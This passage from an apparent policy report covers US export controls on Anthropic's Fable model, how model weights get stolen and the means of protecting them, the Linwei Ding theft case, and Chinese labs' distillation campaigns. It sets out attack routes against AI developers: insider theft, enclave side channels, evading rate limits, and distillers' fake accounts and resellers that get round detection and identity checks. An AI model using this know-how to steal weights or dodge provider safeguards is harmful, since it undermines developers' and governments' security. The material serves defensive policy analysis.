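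The rule also helps Anthropic by excluding object code, the version of a program that computers run. A skilled programmer can often reconstruct source code from object code, though slowly and imperfectly. The regulations still don't treat giving object code to a foreign colleague in the United States as a deemed export.

Commerce would likely reply that access amounts to release because a rival can use distillation to extract the model's capabilities. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek do this. The Harvard essay argues that handing over a program's object code is not a release even though the recipient could laboriously reverse engineer it, so answering a question should not become a release just because distillation is possible.

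Distillation is also a poor justification for an order this broad. The letter barred foreign students from asking even one question, but distillation takes an enormous number of them. At most, it would justify controls on very heavy users or on groups of accounts working together.

Commerce could have avoided some of these difficulties by arguing that particular answers were controlled technology. But the letter named the two models and did not identify any controlled items that their answers would help someone develop or use. The unenforced ECCN 4E091 would not have helped either, because it did not restrict API customers.

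The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic might have had a defence under the EAR's exclusion for widely disseminated software. That seems doubtful, because Anthropic had sold access to many people but had not published the weights.

American sanctions law, which the Treasury administers, restricts some remote services, including certain cloud-based services under the sanctions on Russia. But Congress has barred the use of sanctions powers against "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers, and the Treasury has no close equivalent of the is-informed letter. The Harvard essay concludes that neither export control law nor sanctions law clearly supports what Commerce did.

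Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly approach in future. BIS could identify the technical features that concern it and publish a control in the temporary category it once used for satellite-image software. Every developer would then know which models needed a licence. The control would still leave open whether answering a customer's question counts as exporting the model.

### The lawsuit and the Remote Access Security Act

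Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, challenged the order in court before Anthropic did. The American company, which had built its legal software on Fable and has employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction against enforcement. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the complaint argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, among other laws. It also made the argument about informational materials.

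Legion's reading of the regulations is strong, but it did not guarantee a win in court. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) warns against assuming that judges would reject the government's defence, because courts give the government considerable leeway on national security.

Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued to have them struck down. American courts usually dismiss a case once there is nothing left to remedy, unless the same dispute seems likely to recur. The court is not known to have ruled on whether the controls were lawful. Until a court does, BIS can send another developer a similar letter, and the developer will have to decide within hours whether to obey an order that may be unlawful.

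A bill in Congress would settle much of this. The House passed the *Remote Access Security Act* by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). Its supporters mainly had rented chips in mind, but the House text applies to any item under US export jurisdiction. It would let Commerce regulate a foreign person's use of such an item over a network from a different physical location, if the Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

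That wording would cover a foreigner who used a model running in Virginia, whether the user was in San Francisco or Toronto. Commerce would no longer need to treat a model's answer as a release. It would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations, including the risk they addressed and their likely economic effect, but the committees could not veto them.

The bill would not make users easier to identify. It covers access that happens through negligence, so a provider could face civil penalties for careless checks. The existing standard of intent would still apply to criminal liability. Providers would have a reason to ask for more documents, but someone with good forgeries might still get through.

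Senators from both parties, including the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Ron Wyden, had introduced a Senate version of the *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) in December, and it went to the Banking Committee. The House bill reached the Senate on 13 January. In June the tracking site Congress Docket still showed no further action on it, and FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) was still urging its passage on 25 June, during the shutdown. So when Commerce issued the order, the power that would have suited it best was not yet law.

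The bill is some evidence that existing law does not cover remote access, as Mayer Brown argues, but legislators also pass bills to remove doubt about powers an agency may already have. The three advisory opinions are stronger evidence, because BIS itself had said in them what its rules covered.

### The argument over the order

The best defence of the order is the case for stopping access first and settling the technical merits later, which Loveless, an export lawyer, sets out in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Export law has always covered software and intangible technology, and officials who believe a jailbreak has given foreigners access to dangerous abilities can't wait for a full investigation. A government can also reverse a shutdown, but it can't take back an exploit that an attacker has already obtained.

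Supporters can also point to results, since Anthropic produced the new classifier in under three weeks and promised the government earlier access to future models. If Sacks's account is accurate, a private request had already failed. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block an unsafe model, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power a few days earlier, based on outside testing and with protection against arbitrary or politically motivated decisions.

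Critics objected most to the lack of those protections. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* complains that the government acted without published criteria and against a company it already disliked. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June export order.

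None of that proves the order was a punishment. Officials may have had both a real concern about the jailbreak and a grudge against the company. But Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, and the Cato Institute argues that it should have restricted them too if it thought the restrictions lawful and necessary. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce could end the speculation by explaining the threat and what a company must do to resolve it.

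The order may also have made companies warier of cooperating. Anthropic had shown the government the model before release, under a process that a presidential order of 2 June described as voluntary. In *License to Model* (2026), HSF Kramer asks how voluntary that review is if the government can still impose export controls afterward.

Another objection is that the shutdown hurt cyber defence. Defenders have to find flaws in software before they can repair them, and Anthropic said that they used this level of ability every day. Several allied governments were already relying on Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the order "baffling" because the administration was loosening controls on chip sales to China while cutting off its allies' access to American models.

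The reaction abroad focused on dependence on foreign technology. Just Security's essay on the recall quotes Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, who warned that a country relying on other people's technology "can be unplugged overnight". The essay also points out that a presidential memorandum issued a week before the order had told American security agencies to make sure that no company could cut off an AI system their personnel depended on. Yet the order required Anthropic to cut off allied governments in this way.

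Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, said Amodei had brought the order on himself with "ridiculous fear mongering". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute agreed that Anthropic had invited far-reaching controls, but regarded the order as a serious escalation in political control over AI.

Allied governments can protect themselves from another such letter by running open-weight models on their own computers. Those that do will lose some capability if the best models remain closed. Commerce will also be unable to have their models switched off, even when it has good evidence of danger.

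## Theft of model weights and the means of locking them

Export licensing does not stop theft, so a government that wants closed weights to stay in certain countries depends on the security of whoever holds them. Developers have strong commercial reasons to guard their weights, but a government may want more protection than a company will pay for. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, point out that each extra layer of security costs much more than the last, while much of the benefit goes to the country as a whole. A company might sensibly pay for enough security to keep out criminals and competitors, but not enough to keep out a foreign intelligence service.

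### Ways to reach the weights

The American policy research organisation RAND interviewed 32 experts for its 2024 study on securing model weights, which listed 38 kinds of attack. Attackers had already used the vast majority of these against real computer systems, though not necessarily against AI companies.

An outside intruder may exploit a flaw in the company's software or trick an employee into giving up a password. The intruder needs to reach only the least protected copy of the weights. Developers use weights for training, research, internal work and serving customers, and a copy made for a research experiment may be on a poorly protected machine.

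Insiders already have some of the access that an intruder would need. An intelligence service can bribe or blackmail an employee, or get its own candidate hired. North Korean operatives have obtained technology jobs in the United States with stolen identities and AI-generated pictures, according to Gekker and colleagues. They add that ordinary background checks cover criminal records and past employment, which would not reveal an engineer's gambling debts or a relative under pressure abroad. The deemed-export rules don't help much either, because they depend on nationality and so don't restrict an American employee who takes a bribe.

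Attackers can also go through suppliers. AI companies rely on other people's software and hardware, and an attacker who tampers with either may get in without targeting the company directly. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give someone full remote control of the device it is plugged into. For the higher levels of security, it recommends checking the whole supply chain, including the air conditioners.

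Lawfully exporting weights to a partner's data centre can create opportunities for theft, because it exposes them to the partner's staff and visitors as well as the developer's own. The host government may also be a threat. RAND mostly considers foreign states that try to steal weights secretly, but it warns that weights are significantly harder to protect where the local intelligence services are willing to use state power on their own soil. Its list of attacks includes armed break-ins and military takeovers.

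### RAND's five security levels

The same study proposed a scale that AI companies and governments now use to discuss how well a developer protects its weights. RAND defined each level by the attackers a system could probably stop and listed the minimum measures it thought necessary. The levels are cumulative. The time estimates in the table come from Gekker and colleagues, who published them two years later.

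| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Examples of measures | Time a developer needs to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, a record of who opens sensitive files | No estimate |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers, security reviews by outsiders | No estimate |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Access only through software designed to prevent copying | About one year |
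| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing | Two to three years |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolated sites, help from counterintelligence agencies | At least five years, with government support |

Protection against insiders begins only at level 3. A company at level 2 could have good passwords, encrypted connections and guarded buildings, and still lose its weights to one disgruntled engineer. Levels 4 and 5 differ mostly in how much effort the attacker makes. A leading state can run more than a hundred operations a year of the kind level 4 is meant to stop, but it would mount a level 5 operation rarely and tailor it to one target.

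A developer can adopt every measure listed for a security level and still fail to stop the attackers that level is meant to stop. The lists rest on expert judgement, and the experts disagreed most about what the strongest states can do. RAND suspected that it had, if anything, underestimated what these states can do, because they keep their best methods secret and some will be unknown to the people it interviewed.

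### How secure the leading developers are

Public evidence suggests that developers have basic protections but not ones that would reliably stop a determined state. Gekker and colleagues write that AI laboratories "can reasonably achieve" level 3 within about a year, which implies that at least some had not reached it in 2026. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a study of how to protect research know-how, is slightly more encouraging about the lower levels, saying that the measures they require match practices most leading developers "might already be implementing". Neither study ranks the companies by name.

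In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter protections for its most capable models. It said these were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers, which would put its goal at roughly level 3. Google DeepMind's safety framework includes confidential computing among the planned protections for its highest-risk models, but this does not show that the company already uses it.

Outsiders have trouble checking such statements. According to Gekker and colleagues, AI security has plenty of written standards but no practical, agreed way to establish whether a company complies. Companies can hire specialists to test their systems by attacking them, but no commercial firm can fully imitate a top state. Companies also often underfund the tests or forbid tactics a real attacker would use. Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells these tests, and they disclose that it could profit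 from their recommendations. RAND had independent reviewers check the paper for bias. The complaint about untested defences is still plausible, since government agencies with the relevant attack skills have little reason to share them with a commercial tester.

### Known leaks

RAND counted at least one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the best models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cited Meta's LLaMA, which appeared online in March 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral, which followed in January 2024. Meta had been giving LLaMA's weights to approved researchers, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer. In both cases the developer had willingly shared the weights, and someone then passed them on. A licence for the first transfer would have authorised the sharing that led to the leak.

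The few public cases are weak evidence of how many thefts have happened. RAND reports that most advanced intruders stay inside a network for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company that found such a theft might also prefer not to announce it.

### The Linwei Ding case

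In the best-documented theft from a leading AI developer, a Google software engineer took confidential documents rather than model weights. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who joined Google in 2019, copied more than two thousand pages to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded them to his own computer.

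While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and then founded another, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, writing that he wanted to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure.

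In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted the former Google engineer of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage counts but upheld the trade-secret counts. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) explains that espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, and that Chhabria found too little evidence of this. In his ruling, quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, he wrote that the evidence showed a theft that was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

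Each trade-secret count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay Google about $189,000. Reports of the fine differ. *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) puts it at $25,000, while *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) puts it at $2,500. Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

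In October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities connected to him. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) reported the sanctions as a response to the conviction. *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (China Money Network, 2026) identified the five as Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus, and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. The sanctions rest on a 2023 law against significant theft of American trade secrets, which does not require proof that a foreign government was involved.

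None of the fourteen counts was an export offence. Prosecutors had identified a suspect who was within reach of an American court and had kept the evidence in an account on his employer's cloud service. Even so, they did not indict him until about 22 months after the first upload, and failed to prove a link to the Chinese state.

The case also shows the limits of protecting only the weights, because Google could have locked its weights perfectly and still lost what Ding took. RAND observes that research know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and that an outsider can pick up some of it in a short talk or by glancing at a screen.

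### Limits on outgoing data

The large size of model weights helps the defender. An engineer can memorise the idea behind a new training method but not a terabyte of weights. Someone who steals the file over a network has to keep sending data until all of it is out.

Copying a one-terabyte file of model weights over a connection that carries 100 megabits a second, about the speed of a good home connection, takes roughly 22 hours. An intruder could start on a Friday evening and finish before anyone returned to work on Monday. If the company limits the connection to one megabit a second, the same file takes about 93 days. The intruder has to keep the connection open that whole time, and the security team has longer to notice the unusual flow of data.

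The limit is practical because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. A token of English text is about four bytes, so a server that produces 5,000 tokens a second needs to send only 20 kilobytes a second. Sending out a terabyte of weights at that rate would take about 19 months. By then the developer would probably have released a better model, though a stolen model that could help someone build a weapon would still be dangerous.

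But an intruder who controls a hundred such servers can send a different hundredth of the file from each and finish in under six days, so the company has to monitor the total data sent as well as each connection. The thief can also compress the file first. Barnett cites a 2026 paper by Brown and colleagues which argues that aggressive compression makes weight theft feasible. If a thief could compress the weights to a tenth of their size without ruining the model, the 93 days would become nine.

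The company also has to allow an exception to the limit, because it sometimes needs to move whole models between data centres. That exception needs its own protection, such as approval from two people. A service that produces video needs a far higher limit than one that produces text. A limit on network traffic also doesn't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building, so RAND recommends keeping personal devices away from the machines that hold the weights as well.

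An intruder who breaks into a server may also be able to disable software that limits how fast data can leave it, so RAND calls for limits built into hardware at level 4. Anthropic's 2025 protections included early limits on the rate at which data could leave the systems holding its weights. Such limits slow a theft, but the delay is of little use unless someone is monitoring the systems. Even a three-month delay is short compared with the years that some intruders typically go unnoticed.

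### Encryption and confidential computing

A developer can also try to make stolen weights useless to the thief. Encryption does this well while the weights are in storage or travelling between machines, because the thief gets a scrambled file and must also find the key. It is ordinary practice, and RAND includes it even at level 1.

A computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so an attacker with enough control over the machine can read them from its memory while the model is running. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by making the weights readable only inside a protected area set aside by the processor, often called a secure enclave. The machine's operating system and administrators cannot look into this area.

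Suppose an American developer wants to run a closed model in a German company's data centre. It sends the weights encrypted and keeps the decryption key. When the German server starts, its chip produces a report describing the loaded software and signs the report with a secret key that the manufacturer fused into the chip. The developer's key server checks that the signature is valid and that the software matches an approved version. If so, it sends the decryption key to the chip's secure enclave. The German staff can run the model for their customers but can't copy it in a usable form. If the developer later withholds the key, the server can't load the model the next time it starts.

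This arrangement ties the weights to approved hardware, and a government could make it a condition of an export licence. The chip could also be required to prove its location. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a method in which servers at known places send the chip a challenge and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a millisecond must be less than 150 kilometres from the server. Ansari rates the software version of this method as achievable in the near term.

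To get the weights, an attacker has to break into the enclave, find a flaw in the approved software that runs inside it, or steal the chip's signing key and forge the report. The third method is especially damaging because the developer would then send the decryption key to a machine that offers no protection. A stolen signing key would also defeat the location check. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that another computer near the timing server can use the key to answer for the chip, making the chip appear to be somewhere else.

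Enclaves have a poor record against determined researchers. Ansari lists attacks on Intel's earlier design, SGX, which leaked secrets through side channels, such as the chip's timing, or when someone deliberately caused errors in its calculations. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack on newer designs called TEE.fail. With physical access to a server and equipment costing less than $1,000, they extracted secret keys from up-to-date Intel and AMD processors. They also showed that stolen signing keys could undermine the confidential computing on Nvidia's AI chips, which relies on the main processor. Manufacturers usually answer that they did not design these products to resist someone with physical access to the hardware.

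That answer is reasonable for a bank that rents computers from a large American cloud company and mainly fears hackers or a curious administrator. It is much less reassuring for a developer whose weights are stored in a country whose government wants to steal them.

Confidential computing is partly deployed. The chips are on sale, and Gekker and colleagues report that OpenAI is working with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon, to bring confidential computing to the services that answer customers' requests. They describe a substantial gap between demonstrations and production systems. Companies still have to manage keys for very large numbers of machines and diagnose faults they can't observe directly. Early versions for Nvidia's H100 also protected only one chip at a time, according to Ansari, but a terabyte of weights needs at least 13 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Nvidia planned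 to add protection across several chips in a later generation. Training is further behind because most work so far has focused on running finished models.

### A sealed module for weights

Enclaves are hard to secure partly because they sit inside general-purpose computers, where a flaw in any of dozens of components can expose the weights. Gekker and colleagues propose a secure weight module, a sealed device that would hold the weights, take in questions, do all the model's calculations itself, and return answers. It would have no operating system and no instruction for reading out the weights, so even an intruder who controlled every other computer in the building would have no command to copy them.

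Banks already use sealed devices to protect cryptographic keys. Those devices contain fairly simple circuits, whereas a module for storing model weights would need the equivalent of one or more full AI chips inside the enclosure. It would also have to detect drilling, probing and unusual changes in power, and erase its secrets before an attacker could read them. The attacker would have to get through the enclosure without triggering the erasure, or infer the weights from the module's heat, radio emissions or power use.

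Nobody has deployed such a module. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates of 18 months to four years for developing tamper resistance that could withstand a leading state, and think the complete device is probably several years from production. They suggest it should slow the model by less than 10 per cent, because developers are unlikely to accept much more. One of the better arguments for the proposal is that a simpler device would be easier to check mathematically for flaws than an ordinary processor. Even a perfect module would still give out answers, which a rival could use to train an imitation.

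### Hardware in an adversary's hands

Most locks on model weights are designed for hardware in a guarded building, so they offer less protection once an adversary has the hardware. A hacker working from abroad can attack only over the network, and each attempt may set off an alarm. A state that has seized a server can take it to a laboratory, open the chips and measure them under a microscope. If it has seized several servers and one erases itself, it can try another. It can also keep the encrypted file until someone discovers a flaw in that model of chip. The developer can fix some flaws with software updates, but not on a machine that the adversary has disconnected, and a fault in the hardware's own encryption may require new chips.

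The adversary also needs to succeed only once. After it has extracted a readable copy from one machine, it no longer needs to break the locks on the others.

Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that existing AI chips were secure enough against well-resourced states. In 2026, Ansari still sees a substantial but narrowing gap between commercial technology and what would resist a state with physical access. Ansari argues that governments should aim for hardware that reveals tampering instead of hardware that nobody can break, much as international nuclear inspectors rely on seals. That works for chips whose owner has agreed to inspections. It protects weights less well, because they may already have been copied by the time an inspector finds a broken seal.

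Better locks could even increase the number of places where weights can be stolen. Gekker and colleagues list as an advantage of confidential computing that developers could run closed models on customers' own servers or on internet providers' equipment. This would help customers who want to keep their data local, but it would also put encrypted copies of valuable weights in many more buildings, some much less secure than a developer's own data centre. Whether this is a good trade depends on how long the locks hold, and the history of enclaves is a reason for caution.

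### Proving that a copy is gone

A government might allow an export on condition that the recipient deletes the weights when the licence ends. But an inspector who watches the recipient erase a drive cannot tell whether other copies exist, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem".

Tamper-proof logs of every copy of a model, kept from the first day of training, would help but could not rule out a secret copy. Barnett points out that someone might still have extracted the weights through a side channel, such as the chip's power use, that would not appear in the logs. The developer could do this more easily than an outsider because it has the machines and knows how they work. If a government starts surveillance only after it becomes worried, someone may already have taken a copy.

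Encryption offers a partial solution. If the weights have only ever existed in readable form inside secure hardware, destroying every copy of the key makes all the encrypted files useless, wherever they are. But this proves the weights are gone only if the inspector believes that nobody copied the key and that the secure hardware never leaked.

It is easier to keep weights from leaving in the first place. Scher and Thiergart suggest confining a model to one data centre with strong security and monitoring that data centre closely. Inspectors could then watch a known building instead of searching the world for a file. This would suit a developer that serves foreign customers through an API, but it would rule out the overseas copies that BIS once thought American companies might need.

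## Copying a model through its answers

A developer can keep its model's weights in one guarded data centre, but it still has to send answers to its customers, and a rival can train its own model on those answers, a technique called distillation. The rival doesn't need to break in, because the answers arrive over the internet as ordinary text, without a customs inspection.

### How distillation works

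A company that wants a better programming model first gathers prompts, perhaps 100,000 programming problems, some from public websites and some written by another model. It sends them to a stronger model, the teacher, and saves the answers. Some will be wrong, so the company runs the code and discards whatever fails its tests. It then trains its own model, the student, on the remaining problems and answers.

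The student model learns to predict the teacher model's answer one token at a time. For each token, the training algorithm computes a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher produced. The penalty is about 2.3 when p is 0.1 and about 0.1 when p is 0.9. The algorithm adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total penalty, and after enough examples the student gives answers similar to the teacher's on problems it has not seen.

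In the original method, from 2015, the student learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token, which contain more information than the token it chose. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that companies can't do this through an API, because it doesn't reveal all of those probabilities. They copy only the text, which Lambert thinks is better described as making synthetic data.

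A small published example comes from AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 training examples, in two languages, to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because one expensive query can be used repeatedly.

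The most valuable text is often the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer, since it shows the student how to reach the answer. Anthropic tested the effect of this reasoning by training student models on output from its Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report by 许, a student trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, compared with 71.8 per cent for a student trained only on summaries.

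A developer can also use a teacher model without copying its answers. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria and could use the grades as rewards in its own training. Zhipu, a Chinese developer that operates abroad as Z.ai, used Claude to clean training data and write practice tasks.

### What the student learns

Distillation works best for skills that the teacher model demonstrates fully in text, such as writing code or deciding which software tool to use next. A laboratory that lacks good training data for one of these skills can improve quickly by copying a model that already has the skill.

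But the student does not acquire all the teacher's abilities. It is trained only on answers to the prompts its developer sent, and a small student may lack the capacity to reproduce what a much larger teacher does. Lambert adds that some teachers' answers unexpectedly make a student worse, so choosing and mixing the data is a research problem.

Reinforcement learning also limits how much a company can copy through a model's answers. In this kind of training, a model attempts many problems and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. The attempts have to be the student's own, and Lambert notes that generating them takes most of the computation. A company can buy a teacher's worked solutions, but it still needs chips for this stage.

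The teacher's safeguards don't reliably carry over either. A student learns to refuse dangerous requests only if its training data include refusals, and a company that wants useful answers has good reason to filter those out. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on abuse of its models, describes experiments in which distillation helped a student towards dangerous biological or hacking abilities even though the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects. This is plausible because general reasoning helps with almost everything. A developer therefore can't prevent the problem just by withholding answers on dangerous topics.

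### A lawful technique

Distillation is a standard and lawful technique. Developers use it to make cheaper versions of their own large models, and Lambert describes using other models' output to help build Olmo 3, an American open model. Anthropic calls distillation "illicit" when it is covert, industrial-scale copying without the developer's permission, usually through fake accounts.

Contracts usually ban training a competing model, but Anthropic can give permission and OpenAI's terms allow certain uses. Enforcement has also been selective. Academics and small American developers used to worry about these bans, but Lambert says nobody took action against the smaller ones.

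Many people responded to Anthropic's complaints by pointing to its own record. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, notes that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. The comparison weakens any claim that training on other people's work is wrong in itself, but it does not excuse the stolen credit cards and false identities that Anthropic says the resellers used, which would be fraud whatever the buyer did with the answers.

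### The campaigns Anthropic reported

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is one request and its answer. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

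In June, Anthropic wrote to US lawmakers about a larger campaign. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that in the letter Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

By September Anthropic had raised its count for Alibaba to more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. That period overlaps with the one in the letter, so the two figures can't be added. Alibaba's operators attached to each request an instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning, and Anthropic says the results helped train three versions of Qwen. Over the same three months Anthropic counted 23 million exchanges for Moonshot. It also attributed 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, about 80 times DeepSeek's total in the February disclosure.

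Only some of this traffic became training data. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot passed off the answers as those of its Kimi model and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Forwarding the requests also sent customers' secrets to an American company. One request from DeepSeek contained working credentials for a Russian government database.

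Anthropic based its attributions on internet addresses, technical data attached to requests, and reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the traffic with the company's product plans. These methods are reasonable, and several independent clues are stronger evidence than one. But outsiders can't examine the underlying records, which belong to Anthropic, a competitor of the companies it accused.

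### The September advisory and the replies

The US National Security Agency, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and Federal Bureau of Investigation made similar accusations that month in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development.

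The advisory supports Anthropic's general account, since it covers several American developers and comes from agencies with their own sources, but some of its details are harder to accept. The models that DeepSeek allegedly copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3 include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, many months after DeepSeek first released R1. DeepSeek later updated both of its models, which might explain part of the discrepancy, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the period the agencies give. The agencies' list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone could download.

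The agencies also wrote that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Fable was on sale for three days in June before the government order and returned on 1 July, and Moonshot announced K3 that month. Moonshot therefore had little time to collect the data and train on it, though it could have used data from those few days in the last stage of training.

The agencies said only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. The Reuters review in AsiaOne found official documents that encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but none that instruct companies to copy American models.

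None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. PC Gamer reported that the embassy had called a similar White House accusation in April "pure slander". Chinese officials were more conciliatory in private. When Commerce Department officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, their counterparts defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

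### Why detection must link accounts

A developer can't find distillers by looking for unusually busy customers. The Alibaba letter cites 28.8 million exchanges across 25,000 accounts, an average of about 1,150 per account. Over 45 days, that is about 26 a day, which a programmer who uses Claude at work could easily exceed.

Other campaigns varied widely. The table uses figures from Anthropic's letter and September report. The averages are approximate because several counts are minimums and traffic was probably uneven across accounts.

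| Campaign | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, forwarding customers' requests | 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 13 |
| Alibaba, in the June letter | 45 days | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 | 26 |
| Zhipu, extracting and cleaning reasoning | 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | 280 |
| Alibaba, on its busiest day | 1 day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 860 |

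A limit of 100 exchanges a day would have caught Zhipu and Alibaba's busiest accounts but missed the average account in the other campaigns. It would also have blocked many honest customers, since one programmer's coding agent can send hundreds of requests a day.

Reading individual prompts doesn't help much either. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning completely. Any business might send that, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations on it, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

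The developer therefore has to look for accounts that belong together. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in identical patterns at coordinated times. If a developer can link 1,000 accounts that each send 26 prompts a day, it sees one customer sending 26,000 a day. But honest users can also look linked. For example, students on the same course may use one university network to ask about the same assignment.

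Distillers try to break the links by using disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections that appear to come from ordinary homes. They also spread their requests over several American developers. A campaign divided equally among three developers looks a third as large to each. This is why the three agencies recommended that developers, cloud companies and resellers share what they find.

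### Resellers and the trade in logs

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, but anyone there can buy it from a reseller. Uren describes a large grey market that serves professors, students, programmers and hobbyists as well as AI companies. Some suppliers register accounts in bulk, while others provide foreign phone numbers or accept Chinese payment methods. The customer sends requests to a "transfer station", a server outside the developer's control. The server forwards the requests through one of these accounts and hides their origin.

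Identity checks raise the resellers' costs but don't stop them. Uren reports that the resellers use forged documents, and that when a forgery isn't enough, agents travel to poorer countries and recruit real people to complete the check in person.

Resellers may charge 70 to 90 per cent less than the official price. They can afford to partly because they collect free sign-up credits and divide one subscription among many users. Some charge for a leading model but supply a cheaper one. Companies that train models also buy logs of customers' requests and Claude's answers from resellers.

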